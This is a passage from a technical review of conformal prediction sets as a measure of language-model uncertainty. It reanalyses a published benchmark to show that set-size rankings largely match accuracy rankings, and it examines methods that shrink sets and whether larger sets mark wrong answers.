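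The bound splits the search for the right answer into two steps. The first, finding out whether the answer is in the set, resolves at most $h(\alpha)$ bits of uncertainty. The second, identifying the answer, resolves at most $\log_2 |C|$ bits if it is in the set and at most $\log_2 (K - |C|)$ bits if it isn't.

On most benchmarks each question has one fixed answer, so the answer's entropy given the full text of the question is zero, whichever model is tested. To measure something about the model, we can instead let $X$ be the model's probabilities. The entropy is then the uncertainty about the right answer that remains when only those probabilities are known. It is 0.6 bits for Model 1, because 60% of the questions leave an even choice between two options, and 1.36 bits for Model 2. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets give upper bounds of 1.05 and 1.94 bits.

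Both bounds are well above the true values, and 1.94 is barely below the obvious limit of 2 bits. Correia and colleagues also give a looser bound that needs only the average set size. On four-option questions at a 90% target, this bound exceeds 2 bits once the average size passes about 2.5, so it is uninformative for Model 2.

The inequality implies that little uncertainty remains when sets are small and coverage is high. Large sets are not proof of high uncertainty, because uninformative scores also enlarge them. If an evaluator replaced Model 1's scores with random numbers, its average set size would rise from 1.4 to 3.6, although its probabilities would be as informative as before.

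Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, note that such one-sided bounds don't establish that a reduction in set size measures information. They study how a classifier's sets shrink when it receives an additional input. Their measure of uncertainty is based on a penalty of one point for each option in the set, plus $1/\lambda$ points if the set misses the right answer. They define the information gained as the amount by which the additional input lowers the smallest achievable average penalty. They prove that the reduction in set size lies between the gains at two values of $\lambda$, apart from errors due to limited calibration data and imperfect probabilities. The two values are the probability cut-offs with and without the additional input.

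They also show that the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, is the average of these gains over all values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Set size at one target reflects only a small part of that range. In a simulation, Zhang and Bates compared two inputs that had almost the same mutual information. One shrank the sets more at coverage levels above 60%, and the other did so at lower levels. The result of comparing set sizes can therefore depend on the coverage target.

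### Smaller sets from an unchanged model

The score used to rank the options also affects set size. For calibrated probabilities like those of Model 1, APS with its random draw returns slightly larger sets on average than LAC. Model 1 gives the right option a probability of 1 on 40% of the questions. At a 90% target, APS includes that option 90% of the time on these questions and returns an average of 1.8 options on the rest. Its average set size is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.44, compared with 1.40 under LAC.

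For real models, whose probabilities are only estimates, several methods produce smaller sets than LAC at the same coverage. This shows that the probabilities lack some useful information about the questions or the options.

Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, keep the model and its score unchanged but let the threshold vary between questions. Their method, CPL, trains a function to set each threshold, alternating between steps that shrink the sets and steps that restore coverage. They tested it on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 and the LAC score. A small layer on top of another language model, GPT-2, set the thresholds. The sets were clearly smaller than with a single threshold, and coverage stayed at about 90%.

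For an image classifier with ten classes and an accuracy of 82.6%, CPL reduced the average prediction-set size from 2.36 to 2.06 at a 95% coverage target. Coverage was 95.1% before and 94.8% after. A second classifier, trained to produce small sets, had a slightly lower accuracy of 82.3% but an average size of 2.11 even without CPL. The two classifiers used different amounts of training and calibration data, so the comparison is not exact. CPL also makes coverage less certain, because its guarantee allows for an error that shrinks only as the amount of calibration data grows.

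Checking how stable the ranking of the options is can also improve it. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator rewords each question several times and ranks the options under every wording. An option that ranks near the top under most wordings gets a better score than one that does so only occasionally. This method doesn't change the model, but it requires several runs per question.

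The gains on four-option questions were small. Zeng and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU at a 95% coverage target. The average set size fell from 2.87 to 2.75 in marketing and from 3.42 to 3.31 in clinical knowledge. Uninformative scores would give an average of 3.8. The researchers chose these subjects as examples of improvement, and in most cases their score did about as well as averaging the scores over the wordings.

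The gains were larger for models that match images to descriptions. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes, the average set size for one such model, CLIP, fell from 10.1 to 5.7. Averaging the scores alone reduced it to 6.9, so most of the improvement came from using several wordings rather than from the new score. More detailed results in the same paper show a smaller fall for CLIP on ImageNet, from 10.2 to 8.6, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Across eight other models, the reduction shrank from 33.5% for the least accurate to 4.0% for the most accurate, whose sets were already small.

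Other researchers try to improve the scores by using the model's internal layers. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) combine how much the question changes an answer's probability at each layer with how often the model gives that answer over repeated runs. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so they attribute any reduction in set size to a better ranking of the candidate answers.

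Vishwakarma and colleagues learn the score from labelled examples. Their method, CP-OPT, trains a small neural network on the language model's logits and one of its last internal layers. The network learns to give scores that keep the sets small while keeping coverage close to the target. They then set the threshold using separate calibration questions.

They compared the learned score with the model's own probabilities in 27 settings, covering three models, three tests and three numbers of options. The learned score gave significantly smaller sets at similar coverage in 17 settings. In six more, the sets were smaller but coverage also fell significantly, so part of the reduction came from leaving out more right answers. The other four showed no significant difference. The table gives four of the results with 15 options.

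| Model and test | Accuracy | Size with the model's probabilities (coverage) | Size with the learned score (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, MMLU | 50.8% | 11.71 (94.6%) | 10.04 (94.6%) |
| Gemma-2, ToolAlpaca | 88.0% | 3.54 (96.1%) | 1.77 (95.2%) |
| Gemma-2, TruthfulQA | 56.0% | 11.23 (95.4%) | 9.35 (96.5%) |
| Phi-3, TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 10.72 (95.4%) | 10.30 (96.5%) |

On ToolAlpaca, the learned score halved the average set size without changing the language model. The accuracy column refers to the language model's own first choice, which the new score doesn't affect. But the added network learned from labelled questions, so the smaller sets reflect that training as well as what the language model contains.

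The two TruthfulQA rows show that the choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 have equal coverage under each score, but Phi-3 has smaller sets with the models' own probabilities and larger sets with the learned score. Average set size therefore depends on both the model and the score, and a difference between two models under one score may not hold under another.

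## Does set size rank language models differently from accuracy?

The claim that set size captures differences between models that accuracy does not rests largely on a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2024. They call a model less certain when its prediction sets are larger on average. They reported that more accurate models can be less certain, that larger models can be less certain than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to make models less certain.

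The paper's own figures support a weaker claim, because average set size ranks the models almost exactly as average accuracy does. The exceptions the paper highlights come mostly from the APS score, and all of them disappear when the two extra answer options are removed. A few other real disagreements remain.

### The benchmark

The benchmark has five tasks with 10,000 questions each.

| Task | Source of the questions | What the model chooses |
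|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU | the answer to an exam question |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | an answer that requires reading between the lines of a short story |
| Commonsense inference | HellaSwag | the most likely continuation of an event |
| Dialogue | HaluEval | a reply that fits the conversation and is factually sound |
| Summarisation | HaluEval | an accurate summary of a news article |

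The first three sources have four options per question. The HaluEval questions have two, so Ye and colleagues added two more, taken at random from other questions. They also added "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct, to every question, for a total of six options.

Each model answered every question with three different prompts, all of which included one to five solved examples, depending on the task. The first prompt otherwise contained only the question and its options, the second added a general instruction, and the third added a task-specific instruction. Half of each task's questions were used for calibration and half for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. Each published set size is an average over the three prompts and over the LAC and APS scores.

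The main comparison covers eleven open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their averages over the five tasks and also shows the two scores separately.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size (both scores) | Set size, LAC | Set size, APS | Coverage, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 | 1.64 | 2.70 | 95.2% |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | 1.98 | 2.74 | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 | 2.07 | 2.68 | 94.4% |
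| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 | 2.14 | 2.71 | 93.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | 2.31 | 2.82 | 92.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 3.04 | 94.0% |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.61 | 91.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | 3.03 | 3.23 | 91.1% |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 90.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 90.2% |

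### How closely the rankings agree

The six most accurate models rank in the same order by accuracy and by set size. The only difference further down is that InternLM-7B ranks seventh by accuracy but ninth by set size, behind Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

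$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (2^2+1^2+1^2)}{11 \times 120} = 0.97 .$$

Ye and colleagues don't report this correlation. It is calculated from their published averages, as are the correlations and counts below. The accuracies range widely, from 25% to 74%, which makes a high correlation more likely. But the correlation is still 0.95 without MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, whose accuracies are close to chance.

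The next table compares the rankings task by task, because averages over the five tasks could hide disagreements within each one and because Ye and colleagues base their first finding on the separate tasks. The eleven models form 55 pairs, and the last two columns give the number of pairs in which the more accurate model has the larger sets.

| Task | Rank correlation, LAC | Rank correlation, APS | Reversed pairs, LAC | Reversed pairs, APS |
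|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.90 | 0.71 | 8 | 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 14 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2 | 8 |
| Dialogue | 0.92 | 0.80 | 7 | 12 |
| Summarisation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 9 | 11 |

Under LAC, set size and accuracy rank the two models in opposite orders in 26 of the 275 pairs, and in 19 of those the models' accuracies differ by about six points or less. On reading comprehension, set size and accuracy give the same ranking. Under APS, the order is reversed in 56 pairs.

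### The four reversals behind the first finding

Ye and colleagues cite one pair of models on each of four tasks as evidence that a more accurate model can be less certain. In each pair, one model is between 10 and 19 points more accurate but has the larger average set size. Their appendix gives the set sizes for each score separately and the averages when "I don't know" and "None of the above" are left out.

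| More accurate model / less accurate model | Task | Accuracy | Set size (both scores) | LAC | APS | Both scores, without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B / Llama-2-7B | Question answering | 55.2% / 45.6% | 3.26 / 3.20 | 2.82 / 3.05 | 3.70 / 3.35 | 2.78 / 3.45 |
| Qwen-14B / Yi-6B | Commonsense inference | 91.0% / 76.5% | 2.02 / 1.88 | 1.01 / 1.53 | 3.03 / 2.22 | 1.54 / 1.77 |
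| InternLM-7B / MPT-7B | Dialogue | 43.7% / 24.4% | 3.63 / 3.59 | 3.54 / 3.62 | 3.71 / 3.55 | 3.13 / 3.75 |
| InternLM-7B / Falcon-7B | Summarisation | 34.4% / 24.7% | 4.47 / 3.92 | 4.43 / 3.93 | 4.51 / 3.91 | 3.69 / 3.77 |

In the first three pairs, the more accurate model has the smaller sets under LAC, so the reversal comes entirely from APS. The summarisation reversal holds under both scores but depends on the added options. Without those options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in all four pairs, even when LAC and APS are averaged.

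### How a model with 91% accuracy came to need three options

The result for Qwen-14B on commonsense inference is the oddest of the four. Its first choice is right on 91.0% of the questions, so sets containing only that choice would already exceed the 90% coverage target. LAC's sets are close to this, averaging 1.01 options with 91.4% coverage, whereas APS's sets average 3.03 options with 99.2% coverage.

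This is probably because Ye and colleagues use APS without its random draw. When the model's top choice is correct, its APS score is then the probability the model gives it. To include the correct answer for 90% of questions, the threshold must be at least as high as this probability on roughly nine in ten of the questions that Qwen-14B gets right. For a confident model, that puts the threshold very close to 1.

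A threshold that high lets in options to which the model gives very low probabilities. With a threshold of 0.9992 and option probabilities of 0.99, 0.006, 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the running sums are 0.99, 0.996, 0.998, 0.999, 0.9995 and 1. The first four sums are below the threshold, so four options enter the set even though the first has a probability of 0.99. If the first option had a probability of 0.9995, it would exceed the threshold and the set would be empty.

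The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the model's first choice to every empty set, which probably explains the excess coverage. Without ties, the basic rule covers about 90% of right answers, so filled sets would account for the roughly nine points between 90% and 99.2%. A set can be empty only on a question that the basic rule misses, which is about a tenth of questions, and filling it adds one option. Filling therefore adds at most about 0.1 to the average set size. Sets for the other nine-tenths of questions must average more than three options, which filling cannot explain.

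Ties from rounding could also have contributed, since a computer may store a probability extremely close to 1 as exactly 1. If more than 10% of the calibration scores were exactly 1, the threshold would be 1 and every set would contain all six options. The average size of 3.03 means this did not happen with all three prompts, but it could have happened with any one of them. This account is an inference from the published formulas and results. Rerunning the benchmark with the random draw would test it.

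Software often includes the random draw by default. According to its documentation, *ConformalClsAPS*, an APS routine in the open-source library TorchUncertainty, subtracts a random share of the last option's probability from the score unless the user switches this off. A correct first choice with a probability of 0.99 could then score anywhere from 0 to 0.99. The threshold would not have to be so close to 1, and Qwen-14B's sets would probably be smaller.

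An example in Ye and colleagues' appendix, which gives the prediction sets of Yi-34B, a larger model, for an MMLU question about muscle fatigue, fits this account. With all three prompts, LAC gives a set containing only the right answer, A. APS gives {A, B, D}, {A, F} and {A, E}, where E is "I don't know" and F is "None of the above". The extra options change with the prompt's wording, as one would expect if their probabilities are tiny.

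### Why averaging the two scores doesn't help

Ye and colleagues note that a model's rank by set size can depend heavily on the score function. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B ranks first under LAC but sixth under APS. They cite this as a reason to average the results from the two, so that neither has too much influence.

The two set sizes for Qwen-14B have different coverage, 1.01 options at 91.4% and 3.03 at 99.2%. Their average of 2.02 is not the size that any procedure would produce at 90% coverage, and it still includes half of the APS distortion. Averaging works well for repeated measurements of the same quantity, such as results from three prompts.

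The distortion also affects some models more than others. LAC coverage stays between 88.5% and 91.6% for every model and task, while APS coverage ranges from 89.1% to 99.2%. More accurate models tend to have higher APS coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and average APS coverage across the eleven models. Their APS sets therefore include extra options that weaker models' sets don't, which makes the more accurate models look less certain than they would at equal coverage. The four most accurate models have nearly the same average APS set size, from 2.68 to 2.74, although their accuracies range from 64% to 74%.

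It is still useful to report more than one score, because LAC can leave out the right answer more often on hard questions, and a different score can reverse a comparison between two models. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under several scores. Showing this requires reporting the results for each score separately, as Ye and colleagues do in their appendix, with coverage beside each set size.

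### What the two added options do

Ye and colleagues included the answer options "I don't know" and "None of the above" to make the tasks harder, and conclude that they don't affect the evaluation much. The models rarely choose either. InternLM-7B, for instance, picks one of them on 4.3% of the summarisation questions.

An option can enter many prediction sets without ever being the model's first choice. On summarisation, InternLM-7B's LAC sets average 4.43 of the six options. Only four options could ever be right, so the average set must include at least 0.43 of the two added options. A model that ruled out both added options and guessed among the other four would need only 3.6 options on average, although it would be right less often than InternLM-7B. InternLM-7B's sets are large partly because it fails to rule out two answers that are never right on this test.

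This is a weakness, but only users who offer "None of the above" as an answer could encounter it. When Ye and colleagues left out the added options, InternLM-7B's average set size on summarisation fell from 4.47 to 3.69.

Without the added options, the ranking by set size over all five tasks is even closer to the ranking by accuracy, and the correlation for the eleven models rises from 0.97 to 0.99. The only pair out of order is Llama-2-13B and Qwen-7B, with accuracies of 60.4% and 59.9%. These accuracies come from the six-option version, because Ye and colleagues report set sizes but not accuracies for the shorter one. The models seldom chose the added options, so removing them probably changes accuracy little.

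The pattern differs for models with near-chance accuracy. With six options, the average set size is 3.57 for MPT-7B and 3.75 for Falcon-7B, close to the 3.6 expected from guessing among the four real options. Without the two added options, MPT-7B's average rises to 3.74, even though there are fewer options to include. Ye and colleagues mention this increase but don't explain it.

Tied scores under APS are a plausible cause. On four-option questions, these ties make APS include all four options in every set when a model is guessing. LAC gives such a model an average set size of 3.6, so the mean of the two methods is 3.8, close to the reported figures. With six options, the two that are never right usually rank last, so the right answer seldom has the score of exactly 1 that produces the ties.

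### A disagreement that survives

Qwen-7B's summarisation results are the clearest evidence for the first finding, though Ye and colleagues don't single them out. The model answers only 32.5% of the questions correctly, ranking ninth of the eleven models, but its average set size of 2.92 is the fifth smallest. Three models with higher accuracy have larger sets under both scores, and still do when the added options are removed.

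| Model | Accuracy on summarisation | LAC | APS | Both scores, without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.6% | 3.45 | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 42.2% | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.8% | 3.17 | 3.05 | 2.96 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.5% | 2.93 | 2.91 | 2.84 |

Qwen-7B and Llama-2-7B have almost the same coverage under LAC (90.0% and 89.9%), so unequal coverage doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B's prediction sets are half an option larger on average.

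The design of the questions may explain this. Each question offers an accurate summary of the article, a false summary of the same article and two summaries of other articles. Suppose a model always rules out the summaries of other articles but picks the false summary over the accurate one two times in three. Its accuracy would be 33%, but a set of two options would always include the right answer. Qwen-7B's sets are too large for it to be doing this consistently, but a weaker tendency to do so would still produce low accuracy and fairly small sets.

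If so, set size here measures how well a model rules out summaries of the wrong article, which accuracy doesn't show. This would help someone who wants a short list for a person to check, but it wouldn't make Qwen-7B a safer choice for someone who acts on its first answer, since that answer is wrong two times in three.

Ye and colleagues also compared two models with nearly the same accuracy, where a second measure could be most useful. Mixtral-8x7B has an average accuracy of 73.7% and an average set size of 2.03 options, while Qwen-14B has 74.0% and 2.17. Their average coverage is similar, at 92.6% and 92.9%. However, the set sizes include results from APS, which produces unusually large sets for Qwen-14B on some tasks, so the difference of 0.14 options may not reflect a difference between the models.

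### Larger models

The second finding, that larger models can be less certain, holds for a few results on single tasks. The benchmark's code repository, *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, lists accuracy and set size for several versions of the same models. In the Qwen family, average set size falls from 3.38 at 1.8 billion parameters to 2.63 at 7 billion, 2.17 at 14 billion and 2.06 at 72 billion, while accuracy rises from 42% to 78%. Average set size also falls with each increase in model size in the Llama-2, Yi, DeepSeek and Falcon families.

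When each model version is compared with the next larger one on each task, the larger model has larger prediction sets in five of the 40 comparisons.

| Smaller and larger version | Task | Accuracy | Set size | Set size without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B | Question answering | 44.8%, 55.2% | 3.20, 3.26 | 3.43, 2.78 |
| Qwen 14B, 72B | Reading comprehension | 91.5%, 91.9% | 1.74, 1.90 | 1.41, 1.52 |
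| Qwen 14B, 72B | Dialogue | 73.9%, 77.1% | 1.94, 2.09 | 1.67, 1.59 |
| Llama-2 13B, 70B | Summarisation | 60.1%, 57.4% | 2.24, 2.25 | 2.18, 2.07 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | Commonsense inference | 76.5%, 94.0% | 1.88, 1.90 | 1.77, 1.52 |

Set size and accuracy don't disagree in the Llama-2 result, because the larger model is also less accurate. Without the added options, the only remaining disagreement is in reading comprehension. Both Qwen models answer more than 90% of those questions correctly, and at that accuracy LAC sets contain close to one option and provide little information about a model. Qwen-14B's average set size of 1.74 is the mean of 1.00 under LAC and 2.47 under APS. If Qwen-72B's LAC size is also about 1, its APS size must be about 2.8, and the whole difference between the models' averages comes from APS.

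### Instruction tuning

The third finding is harder to assess because Ye and colleagues show it only in charts that average over the tasks and both scores. They compared base models from four families with their instruction-tuned versions, using both the chat format on which the tuned model had been trained and the plain format used for the base model.

Tuned Llama-2, Yi, Falcon and DeepSeek models had larger sets than their base models with both formats, except for the 67B DeepSeek model with the plain format. Changes in accuracy were less consistent. All three tuned Llama-2 models were less accurate with the chat format, but with the plain format accuracy rose for the 7B and 13B models and fell for the 70B model. Accuracy fell for tuned Yi models and rose for tuned DeepSeek models with both formats. Tuned Falcon models were more accurate with the plain format.

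In several of these cases accuracy and set size rose together, so lower accuracy alone can't explain the finding. Instruction tuning could enlarge the sets by making models very confident in some wrong answers. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo note in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies up to early 2026, that tuning often leaves a model's probabilities poorly calibrated. Overconfidence that varies from question to question can enlarge sets under any score.

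Another possibility is that instruction tuning enlarges prediction sets only under APS, by pushing the threshold towards 1, as it seems to do for Qwen-14B. Separate results for LAC and APS would show which explanation is right. Until then, the finding is best read as specific to this procedure rather than as a general effect of instruction tuning.

### Chance, prompts and the choice of target

Ye and colleagues publish the set sizes without error bars and mark the checklist question about error bars as not applicable. Some of the differences they discuss are small enough that error bars would matter. With 5,000 calibration questions, the true coverage of a threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If the next options to enter the sets have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2, a 0.4-point change in coverage changes the average set size by 0.02 to 0.04 options. The gap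 of 0.04 between InternLM-7B and MPT-7B on dialogue could therefore be due to chance.

Prompt wording has a larger effect. Ye and colleagues tested four large models on summarisation with each prompt separately, using LAC. Each model's average set size varied by 0.06 to 0.15 options between prompts. Three of the four reversals that support their first finding have gaps of 0.14 or less. Averaging over three prompts makes the set sizes more stable, but three is a small sample of the possible wordings.

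The prompt also changed how two models ranked by set size. With the plain prompt, Llama-2-70B had slightly smaller sets on average than DeepSeek-67B (2.08 against 2.10). With the general instruction, DeepSeek-67B had the smaller sets (2.03 against 2.21), and with the task-specific instruction both averaged 2.18. The ranking by accuracy also depended on the prompt.

Ye and colleagues varied the coverage target for only one model family, Llama-2, and the ranking didn't change. For targets between 70% and 95%, the 70B model had smaller sets than the 13B model, which had smaller sets than the 7B model. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that rankings don't depend on the target, but the accuracies of these models are 12 to 14 points apart, so their order was unlikely to change. Models with similar accuracy would be a stricter test.

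How the questions are grouped matters more. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues used a single threshold for all five tasks instead of one for each task. Sets became larger for all 17 models, and the two most accurate models switched order by set size. With separate thresholds, Yi-34B's sets averaged 1.93 answers and Qwen-72B's averaged 2.06. With a shared threshold, the averages were 2.18 and 2.10, although coverage also differed, at 94.5% and 92.3%.

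### Later benchmarks

The largest later comparison of models contradicts the first two findings. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to 18 open and closed vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using six datasets and three scores. According to their abstract, larger models were consistently better at expressing uncertainty, and more certain models were more accurate. All the models did worse on mathematical and reasoning tasks.

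This agrees with the reanalysis of Ye and colleagues' figures, but it is not a direct replication, because the models and tasks are different and images add another source of error. Ashby and colleagues also found that methods for vision-language models exceed their coverage targets more than methods for text-only models do, which makes set sizes harder to compare between the two kinds of model.

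*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems that look up documents before answering, comparing eight retrieval methods on eight datasets from areas such as medicine, programming and mathematics. For datasets with free-text answers, another language model wrote plausible wrong answers to make the questions multiple-choice. Higher accuracy often came with smaller sets, but this did not hold when the retrieved documents were irrelevant or noisy, especially if the model knew little about the subject.

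Noisy retrieval could plausibly make accuracy and set size diverge. A misleading document can make a model confident in a wrong answer, leaving the right one with a very low probability. A few such questions hardly change accuracy, but they can move the threshold enough to enlarge the sets for all questions. However, Nguyen and colleagues also average LAC with an APS score that has no random draw, so some of the disagreement they report could have the same cause as the result for Qwen-14B.

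Neither of these studies sets out to rank text-only reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Such models are also harder to test this way, because their working has usually settled on one answer by the time they give an option letter. The letter's probability is then likely to be close to 1 whether or not the working is sound. If the evaluator uses APS without the random draw, an accurate model can end up with large sets as a result. LAC avoids that problem, but on a test where the leading models are right more than 90% of the time, it gives them all sets of about one option at a 90% target.

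## Does a larger set mark an answer that is more likely to be wrong?

On average, an answer with a larger set is more likely to be wrong. Two studies grouped a language model's answers by set size, and in both, answers with larger sets were right less often. There is much less evidence that set size identifies wrong answers better than the option probabilities used to compute it.

### Accuracy by set size

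In the earlier study, Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects with a 90% coverage target. They split each subject's questions at random 100 times and averaged the results. In every subject, accuracy fell as set size grew.

The paper shows this in a chart without printing the figures, but another of its results gives a rough accuracy for sets of one. A LAC set with one option contains only the model's first choice, so it covers the right answer exactly when that choice is right. In most subjects, these sets had coverage close to 90%, so the model was right on about 90% of those questions.

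In the harder subjects, few sets can have had only one option. The average set in college chemistry had 3.6 of the four options, the same as for a model that guesses. If a share $s$ of the sets have one option and the others have at most four, the average is at most $4-3s$. For college chemistry, $s$ is therefore at most 13%, or six or seven of the 50 test questions in each split. In marketing, where the average was 2.4, up to 53% of the sets could have had one option.

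Ye and colleagues give exact figures for InternLM-7B on MMLU questions with six options, where its overall accuracy is 48.4%.

| Set size | Accuracy, LAC | Accuracy, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | no such sets |

Accuracy falls substantially as sets grow under both scores, but the decline is uneven. Under LAC, answers are right equally often when the set has three options as when it has four, so a fourth option indicates almost no added risk of error. LAC's single-option sets are right only 80% of the time because the 90% target applies to all questions together, not to each set size.

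The model's probabilities explain most of this pattern. Suppose a four-option test has a LAC cut-off of 0.10, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.10. When the set has only one option, the other three are each below 0.10, so the top option's probability is above 0.70. It is at most 0.70 when the set has all four, because the other three are each at least 0.10. If the probabilities are even roughly accurate, the top option will be right more often when the set has one option than when it has four.

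Sets of intermediate size are harder to interpret. With two options, the top probability can be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.90. Consider two questions with these probabilities:

- 0.73, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 give a set of one.
- 0.88, 0.11, 0.005 and 0.005 give a set of two.

If the model is well calibrated, its answer to the second question is more likely to be right, even though that question has the larger set. Set size depends on how many other answers pass the cut-off, whereas the risk of error depends on the other answers' combined probability.

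### Entropy and top probability

One could also look for doubtful answers using the entropy of the option probabilities or the top probability, neither of which requires labelled questions. Ye and colleagues argue that set size is more reliable than both, based on three comparisons, all with InternLM-7B.

The first converts entropy $H$ into perplexity, $2^H$, which is 1 when one option has all the probability and equals the number of options when all are equally likely. It then treats perplexity as a set size and measures the resulting coverage.

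| Task | Conformal size (coverage) | Perplexity (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 3.49 (90.7%) | 2.89 (83.4%) |
| Reading comprehension | 2.19 (93.3%) | 2.39 (95.5%) |
| Commonsense inference | 3.28 (90.1%) | 3.97 (96.3%) |
| Dialogue | 3.63 (90.4%) | 3.42 (86.8%) |
| Summarisation | 4.47 (90.3%) | 4.33 (87.1%) |
| Average | 3.41 (91.0%) | 3.40 (89.8%) |

Perplexity's coverage varies by 13 points between tasks because entropy doesn't depend on which option is right. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 1.23 bits and the perplexity is 2.3, whether the right answer is the option with 0.70 or the one with 0.02. Conformal prediction uses the right answers to the calibration questions to set its cut-off, so if the model always gave the right answer 0.02, the cut-off would fall to 0.02 and the sets would contain all four options.

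Labelled answers affect set size only through the cut-off, which is the same for every question. Using them helps when comparing models or tasks, but not when judging a single answer. Once the evaluator has fixed the cut-off, set size is the number of options with probabilities above it, and swapping the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one doesn't change that number. Set size therefore gives no more information than entropy about whether the model is right on a particular question.

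The second comparison uses expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Over the five tasks, this error averages 8.35 points for set size, 8.46 for entropy and 8.61 for top probability. These differences are small for a single model, and on question answering all three measures have the same error, 15.83 points.

The identical figures suggest that each measure served only to sort the questions into groups. With $n_g$ of $N$ questions in group $g$, the error is

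$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_g - \text{accuracy}_g\big| .$$

If the model is overconfident in every group, the error equals its overall confidence minus its overall accuracy, however the groups are formed, so it describes the model rather than the measure. Set size may also get a lower error because it has only six possible values, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. If this reading is right, the lower average error for set size is not evidence that it identifies wrong answers better.

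In the third comparison, Ye and colleagues divided the model's logits by temperatures from 0.2 to 10 before computing the probabilities. A low temperature makes the model look very confident, and a high one gives all options similar probabilities. The size and coverage of the conformal sets stayed fairly stable across temperatures. Perplexity was small at low temperatures, with low coverage, and large at high temperatures.

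This comparison favours conformal prediction because it uses labelled questions to reset its threshold at each temperature, whereas perplexity uses no labels. An evaluator could use the same labelled questions to choose a good temperature and then compute perplexity. The stability also means that set size gives little warning of overconfidence, as an earlier section showed.

None of these comparisons tests how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. A direct test would be to rank the questions by uncertainty under each measure, discard the most uncertain ones and compare accuracy on the rest.

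### Using every target instead of one

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger sets mark answers that are more likely to be wrong, but they used image classifiers. They argue that set size at a single $\alpha$ is too coarse a measure of uncertainty. On a four-option test, set size can take at most five values (zero to four), and many questions therefore have sets of the same size.

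Their alternative starts from conformal p-values. For a candidate $y$ with nonconformity score $s(y)$, and calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the p-value is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(y)\}}{n+1} .$$

An option's p-value is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as bad as its own. The prediction set at $\alpha$ contains every option whose p-value is above $\alpha$, so the p-values determine the sets for every $\alpha$. They are not probabilities of being right and need not add up to one.

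Chau and colleagues study several ways to turn the p-values into one number. One is the generalised Hartley measure, which is the average of $\log_2$ of the set size over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, with the top option added to any empty set. The table gives this measure for the five test questions in the first section's worked example, which had nine calibration questions.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | First choice | Set size at α = 0.2, empty set filled | P-values | Average log size |
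|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | right | 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.55, 0.32, 0.08, 0.05 | wrong | 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.45, 0.38, 0.12, 0.05 | right | 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | right | 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.05, 0.81, 0.10, 0.04 | wrong | 1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 |

On the third question, the set has four options for $\alpha$ below 0.1, three between 0.1 and 0.2, two between 0.2 and 0.3, and one above that. The average is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1.58 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$.

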